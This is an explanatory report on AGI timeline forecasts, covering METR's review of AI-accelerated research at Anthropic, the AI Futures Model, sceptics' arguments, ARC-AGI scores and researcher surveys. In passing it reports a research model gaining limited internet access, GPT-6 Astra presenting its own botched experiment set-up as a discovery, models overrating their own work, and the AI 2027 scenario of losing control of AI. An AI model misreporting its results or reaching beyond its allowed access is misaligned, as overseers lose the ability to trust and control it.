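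Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

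Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and so might have had a reason to exaggerate its progress. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

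METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes further and believes, based on the published report, that Anthropic has already reached the level its safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration.

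An acceleration at Anthropic now looks more likely than not, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more, which is enough to change a forecast. If AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If it causes 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the lower result would hardly have surprised him.

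### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known account of where the loop might lead is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that automates coding early in 2027, automates AI research later that year, and has superintelligent AI by about the end of the year. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and people lose control of AI, and in the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control. The scenario describes one path in detail and gives no probabilities, and some of the group thought a later date more likely.

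The group, now the AI Futures Project, makes its probability forecasts with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Each run works through the same cycle many times:

1. Human engineers and AI supply coding labour, which combines with compute to determine how many experiments the company can run.
2. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, determines how much the company learns from each one.
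3. The resulting research improves algorithms, with diminishing returns.
4. Better algorithms and additional training compute raise effective compute.
5. Higher effective compute makes AI better at coding and gives it better research taste, which feeds into the next cycle.

Since August the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI before better algorithms can help, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely. Each forecaster chooses ranges for the inputs, and running the model thousands of times with values from those ranges produces a probability distribution over dates.

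The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute would produce an Automated Coder (AC). An AI counts as an AC if a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version based the estimate on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an AC would have, and Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required at 80% success from three years to one after one impressive model. The group therefore added two alternatives, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and it prefers the coding uplift method.

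### The uplift formula

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a short version of the uplift method that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the formula tracks the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals:

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>now</sub> − 1))

*T* is the time until an AC arrives, *D* is the doubling time, *U*<sub>now</sub> is today's coding uplift and *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift an AC would provide. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an AC would arrive in May 2028.

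The next table changes one of his values at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of an AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, as in Anthropic's survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
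| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift of 32 for an AC | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of target affects the forecast least, which is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, for which the evidence is weak. In Anthropic's surveys, the excess grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

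He argues that exaggeration by employees has little effect on the doubling time, because a constant bias cancels out. This is right if they always overstate the excess by the same factor. But their enthusiasm may grow with each new tool, which would make the uplift appear to grow faster than it does.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how sensitive the formula is to today's uplift. If researchers had a tenfold uplift in November, as Cotra guesses, and coding uplift was no higher, the excess would only have to grow from 9 to 19. That would take about five months and put the AC in April 2027. Assuming an uplift of ten instead of two therefore makes the forecast about a year earlier, and neither the trials nor the surveys can settle which figure is right.

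### How the group's forecasts changed in 2026

The group brought its forecasts forward three times between January and November. The dates in the table are medians.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's date for an AC | Eli Lifland's date for an AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an AC. Kokotajlo's August median is earlier than the short formula's May 2028 date because it comes from his overall forecast, which combines several methods and allows growth to speed up.

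The forecasters disagreed more about late dates than early ones. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Their 10th percentiles, January and June 2027, were five months apart. In October 2026 the press reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2034, but that was an older forecast.

In November the group published a forecast for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues reported that they all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had previously given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would count as AGI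 under most definitions that leave out physical work.

METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. The group inferred from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group then estimated in several ways when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Arrival of a SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
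| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most use data from Anthropic, and if the recent acceleration is smaller than METR believes, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. The first four methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if one occurs.

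The February 2027 result needs particular caution. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. Such an unlikely result suggests that the model, the measurement or both are wrong. Keeping only the few runs that match doesn't resolve this, because they may match for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. When the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the remaining runs gave later dates. They looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

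Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction also suggest that the forecasters were too slow to change their minds. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision. But there are only four medians in this series, and AI did make unusually fast progress in 2026.

### From automated research to AGI

Companies could automate AI research without getting AGI soon afterwards. How soon AGI follows depends on whether using AI to build better AI can accelerate progress even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

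Suppose the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. Each doubling also doubles the labour that AI supplies, but requires 50% more research than the one before. If research output depended only on labour, successive doublings would take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into two years. If experiments mattered as much as labour and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling the labour would raise research output only 1.41-fold. The doublings would then take 6, 6.4 and 6.8 months, so progress would gradually slow. Fast growth in the number of chips could speed it up again.

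In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses METR's findings to judge each part of this loop. He thinks they show that better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. They also count against the argument, made by some economists, that a fixed supply of compute would cancel nearly all the benefit, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in compute. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case AI could not discover and use them without more chips.

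Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research will come much sooner than he had thought, but that a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards "could go either way". He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that such an acceleration will happen. Even without it, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

With that smaller speed-up, AGI could still arrive a few years after AI research is automated. If AGI needed another millionfold increase in effective compute after that point, the increase would take 1.8 to 2.7 years, compared with 5.4 years at 13-fold yearly growth. A trillionfold increase would take 3.6 to 5.4 years, and a thousandfold increase would take about a year or a little more.

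A SAR also only needs to be good at AI research, where many results are easy to measure. Making AI as good as a lawyer or a hospital manager may require data from those professions and feedback that takes months to arrive. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, so the doubled pace may not apply to those professions. But a company with a SAR could set thousands of copies to work on any remaining problem, including how to learn from less data.

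The case for a short gap is therefore reasonable, but it rests on less evidence than the case for automated research itself. Nobody has yet seen AI run a research programme without people, let alone produce AI that is good at everything else.

### The assumption that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project forecasts how soon companies could build these systems if they tried. The August dates are for development as fast as technically feasible, and the November dates are for development without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Predicting when the systems will actually arrive also requires a forecast of what companies and governments will do.

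Support for slowing down grew in 2026, including among the people building AI. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR's assessment ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to show whether Anthropic followed his advice.

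OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Even if all its research had stopped both times, the delay would have been less than a month, far too little to matter in a forecast with a range of several years. A pause at one company also delays the first SAR by no more than that company's lead over its nearest competitor.

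An industry-wide slowdown would have a much larger effect. If every company halved its pace, a SAR that was 12 months away would take 24. A complete one-year pause would probably delay it by somewhat less than a year if chip factories kept working, because companies would have more compute when they resumed.

The possibility of a slowdown also lowers the probability that a SAR arrives by a given year. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it by then. If these two estimates are independent, the overall chance is 45%. In practice they are probably linked, because faster progress and more alarming incidents make governments more likely to act.

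Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to bring about such a slowdown. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe. If governments took their advice and no SAR arrived in 2027, the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

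## The argument that current methods lack something essential

Forecasts based on computing power, task length or research speed all assume that better versions of today's AI can become AGI. If AGI needs an ability that text prediction and reinforcement learning can't produce, these trends could continue for years without leading to AGI. Several well-known researchers and writers think such an ability is missing, though they disagree about which one.

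A much-quoted survey suggests that most AI researchers doubted that current methods would be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a poll of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

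The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. The question also left "current approaches" undefined. Someone who took it to mean ever larger text predictors could have answered "unlikely" while expecting much from reasoning models, which OpenAI had first released only in September 2024. The question also did not cover timing, so a respondent could have answered "unlikely" and still expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2030.

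### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the most sweeping criticism. He considers language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which is betting $1.03 billion on a different kind of AI, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

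Yann LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, he said, because their sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

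LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. In his preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network compresses video into an abstract summary and a second predicts how that summary will change, so the system does not try to predict every pixel. A robot can then compare possible actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In June 2025 his team at Meta trained such a system on more than a million hours of video and just 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory 65–80% of the time.

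In March 2025 LeCun guessed that researchers would get this approach working on a small scale in three to five years and reach human-level AI within a decade or so. He expects human-level AI to require a change of method, but not necessarily to arrive very late.

If LeCun is right, language models should struggle to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. Evidence from 2026 contradicts the broad form of that claim. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on games with no instructions and reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model worked out the mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. But these games proceed in turns and follow exact rules, so Astra's success is weak evidence about wet roads or slippery dishes, where LeCun's argument is strongest. His alternative, JEPA, has not solved those problems either.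 Tech Times reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models remain brittle.

### Generalising beyond the training data

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on others. In December 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, meaning the kind of explicit rules and programs that computers have always followed reliably.

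Gary Marcus often cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers. They tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models solved small stacks but failed completely by about ten discs, even when the researchers supplied the method. Critics replied that the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so a model must write out 1,023 moves without error to solve ten discs. The same models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus answered that a general intelligence should be able to follow a simple procedure itself. The dispute is partly about whether a model that needs a program to solve the puzzle has the ability to solve it, a distinction that matters little to an employer who lets the model use one.

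Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no solution exists for a model to memorise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. OpenAI later proved a result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

On November 20 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to any size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks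 every step of a proof.

Volunteers verified the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
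- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only recombine what they have read. LeCun can accept the results, since he already grants that such models are good at mathematics, but a new 17-million-line argument is not a "predictable sequence" in any ordinary sense.

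Marcus may still be right about work that, unlike a proof, a computer can't check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include much of AI research but not, for example, judging a marketing plan. The proof also doesn't show that AI can choose its own questions, because an expert worked with Claude on one that mathematicians had posed long before.

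Marcus can fairly say that symbolic tools contributed to this success, because Lean is one. But that means companies have already begun to add what he thought was missing, so his argument no longer supports a late arrival date for AGI.

### Learning a new skill efficiently

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how many it has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

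Chollet and his colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained" by the knowledge a model already contained. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task, and the best commercial model scored 37.6%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later the winning entry scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%.

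ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grid puzzles with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. People can solve every game. The table shows how quickly AI improved, both with ARC Prize's own software and with an adapter suited to each company's models.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's own software | Company-specific adapter |
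| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The spring scores come from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the July score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The 98.6% that OpenAI publicised for Astra in September also came from a run with the adapter, but at a different reasoning setting.

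Constantin argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra's near-perfect result was due to the harness, the software surrounding the model. With ARC Prize's software, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI found that similar settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

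Constantin's point is a weak reason to expect AGI to arrive late, though it matters for comparing companies. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. If ordinary software can restore that memory and raise a score by 37 points, the model already had most of the ability. The best score without the adapter has also risen from under 1% to 81% in less than nine months.

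Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it met Chollet's standard of efficiency within the games. Its training was far less efficient. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train leading models on many trillions. This difference counts less against the models if their training corresponds to the evolution that shaped the human brain as well as to a person's childhood. For forecasting, efficiency after training matters more, because a company has to train each model only once.

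Smaller systems also did well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open-weight model, one graphics card and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than one breakthrough, which fits the view that engineering can fill some of the gaps sceptics point out.

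Chollet has also changed his forecast, saying in August 2025 that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Chollet's earlier criterion was that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The new test may be a fair test of AGI, but it could depart from that criterion, because most people rarely have an idea that nobody has had before.

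### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models can't get better at a job over several months the way a new employee does, because their parameters stay fixed after training. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next. A beginner wouldn't play well on the first attempt, however good the instructions were.

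Patel thought there was an even chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same chance that it could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar job by 2032. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would soon release early forms of continual learning but would need another five to ten years to match people.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, agreed with much of this when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He said that AGI was about a decade away and that nobody could tell a model something and expect it to remember. By February 2026 he was more impressed by AI coding agents, writing that they had barely worked before December and had worked since, but he didn't give a new date for AGI.

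On this view, a model should do no better in its hundredth hour on a job than in its first. That is no longer true of short jobs. The agents in Frieder's system learn each game as they play, without any change to their parameters, and saved notes let them continue after their working memory fills up. Patel can reply that a game lasts hours and has rules that fit on a page, whereas an experienced employee's knowledge of clients, colleagues and past mistakes is much harder to write down.

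Nobody has published a good test of this reply. Such a test would have to follow one AI model through the same job for several months and compare its improvement with a new employee's. Companies release new models so often that few customers would keep an old one that long. Frequent releases also weaken Patel's argument a little, since a developer can train each new model on the work that many copies of the last one did, and human employees cannot pool their experience this way.

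### Physical work

Robots still lag far behind software. The internet contains vast amounts of text but very few records of what hands feel when they tie a knot or pack a box. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that video captures none of what they detect. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

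Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a good demonstration into a product. Karpathy recalls a faultless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area, and its cars still operate only in areas the company has prepared for. Karpathy attributes the delay to a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

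The self-driving case is a good guide to work where a single error can kill someone, such as surgery or operating heavy machinery. It is less relevant to packing boxes or to most office work, where someone can correct a mistake. AI that does the work of engineers could speed up robot design, but people would still have to build and test the robots.

Slow progress in robotics delays only the milestones that include physical work, such as high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. If Brooks's prediction is correct, those milestones will not arrive before 2037.

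### Epoch AI's test with its own work

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks and six models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65% of the grading criteria and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

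*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Marcus and Patel would expect this kind of error, and no automatic check would have caught it.

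The way Epoch AI selects tasks for the test makes the result look worse for AI than it is. Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch AI drops each task that models learn to do, models will always fail the ones that remain.

The pass mark is also strict, because the work must meet every criterion. Suppose a task had 20 equally difficult criteria and a model met each one independently. With a 65% chance of meeting each criterion, the model would pass about one time in 5,000. At 82% it would pass about one time in 50, and at 97% more than half the time. A model can therefore improve a lot before it passes any tasks, then soon start passing many. Real criteria differ in difficulty, so the last few may take much longer to meet than the first.

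The two rounds give mixed evidence about the pace of improvement. The leading Claude model scored 65% in October and its successor 82% in November, while OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. The staff member who first tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI found that AI failed every task, but expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work, supports the same conclusion. It uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result has risen from 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best AI still fails at most of these projects. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton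 business school, calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), using a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds its weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors.

### How long a missing idea would delay AGI

LeCun, Chollet, Patel and Karpathy think current methods are insufficient, but they expect researchers to find better ones. The estimates they gave in 2025 for the arrival of AGI still fall between about 2030 and the mid-2030s.

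A missing idea delays AGI only if researchers find it after everything else is ready. If AGI needs computing power that companies won't have until 2031, an idea found in 2029 causes no delay. The delay also depends on how many ideas are missing and whether researchers can look for them at the same time. The next table shows how many years it would take to have an even chance of finding them all. The yearly chance of finding each idea is invented.

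| Missing ideas | 15% a year, searched for together | 15% a year, one after another | 30% a year, searched for together | 30% a year, one after another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 28.7 | 5.7 | 13.1 |

AGI could therefore still arrive around 2030 if only one idea is missing. It would be delayed by decades only if several ideas were missing, each hard to find and each depending on the one before. Automated research could raise the chance of finding a missing idea in any given year, though there is much weaker evidence that AI can produce fundamentally new ideas than that it can test and improve existing ones.

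Results on the first ARC-AGI test are an example of a real gap in AI methods. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, despite a huge increase in training compute, so scaling wasn't working. Then OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering, and in December 2024 a version of its o3 model scored 76%. The lack of this idea had held AI back on the test for more than four years, but the score rose within months once OpenAI had it. By comparison, scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for only a few months.

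A long delay would become more likely if scores on some important ability stayed flat through several generations of models while other abilities improved, and if the usual remedies, such as more reasoning, better notes and more practice, made little difference. ARC-AGI-4 could provide such evidence from 2027. So could Epoch AI's research tasks, if in 2028 models still mistook their own errors for discoveries. Robotic dexterity comes closest to this pattern today. For cognitive work, the best candidate is learning over months on the job, but no test measures it, so nobody knows whether models are improving.

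## What surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders predict

Many of the most quoted dates for AGI come from asking people instead of extending a trend. AI Impacts surveys thousands of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, and the heads of AI companies give dates in interviews. People can consider things that no formula includes, such as doubts about whether models will learn on the job. But their dates run from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range depends on who is asked, the exact question, and how the answers are combined.

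### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, about 15% of the people it contacted. A low response rate distorts the results if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply. To limit this, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content in its invitations. It then compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. That is reassuring, but nobody can check the opinions of the 85% who did not take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

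*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the survey, but most respondents were giving opinions on a question they had not studied closely.

AI Impacts produces its headline date in four steps:

1. Half the respondents name the number of years until they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half give the chance that it will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.
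2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers.
3. For every future year, it takes the average of the probabilities on all these curves.
4. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The two versions of the question in step 1 give very different results. In 2023, people who named years expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, 17 years away, while people who named probabilities expected it by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and the difference comes from the question. This may be because people treat the periods they are given as a hint about a sensible answer.

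In step 3, AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of years, because a few people give enormous numbers of years. The mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000 years. But averaging probabilities gives extra weight to confident minorities. If three people see a 95%, a 20% and a 5% chance of AGI by 2050, the average is 40%, twice the middle answer. The headline date is therefore not the date a typical respondent would give.

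Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median probability for each year instead of the average. This moves the early part of the forecast later and the late part earlier, so the forecast looks more certain. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement. The choice of curve in step 2 made almost no difference to the combined result.

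### What researchers predicted from 2016 to 2023

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts included researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but those from the two original conferences answered similarly to the other respondents, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

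The 13-year shift is slightly smaller than the 17-year gap between answers to the two versions of the HLMI question. It is still good evidence that opinions changed, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of versions in both surveys, but the date itself is less reliable than the direction of the shift.

AI Impacts also made an indirect estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median field would reach that level in 19 years, around 2042. This is close to the HLMI forecast and more than 70 years earlier than the FAOL forecast.

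### Why two similar milestones are 69 years apart

HLMI and FAOL describe almost the same event, yet the 2023 survey's forecast dates for them are 69 years apart. The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski lists, so averaging did not create it.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
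| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

AI Impacts doesn't know the cause, but the order of the questions probably contributes. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a diplomat may give a later date than someone who has only read "every task".

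Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted, which could also affect the forecasts more than it seems. If respondents saw a 30% chance that a war or another disaster would permanently stop progress, the HLMI forecast would have to reach 71%, rather than 50%, for the overall chance to be even. The average forecast reaches 80% only in 2110, so the date could easily move by decades. There is no evidence that researchers are that pessimistic, and the difference in wording cannot explain why they gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and HLMI 30%.

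Adamczewski found that experts' individual forecasts of the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average forecast is close to neither cluster, and it rises so slowly that it doesn't reach 80% until the 2840s.

Writers who give a single date usually choose the earlier one, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), over the later one, for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had also chosen the earlier date when reporting its previous survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a headline date that, according to a note beside it, "biasedly" leaves out the FAOL answers. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment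 as well as capability, but the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption.

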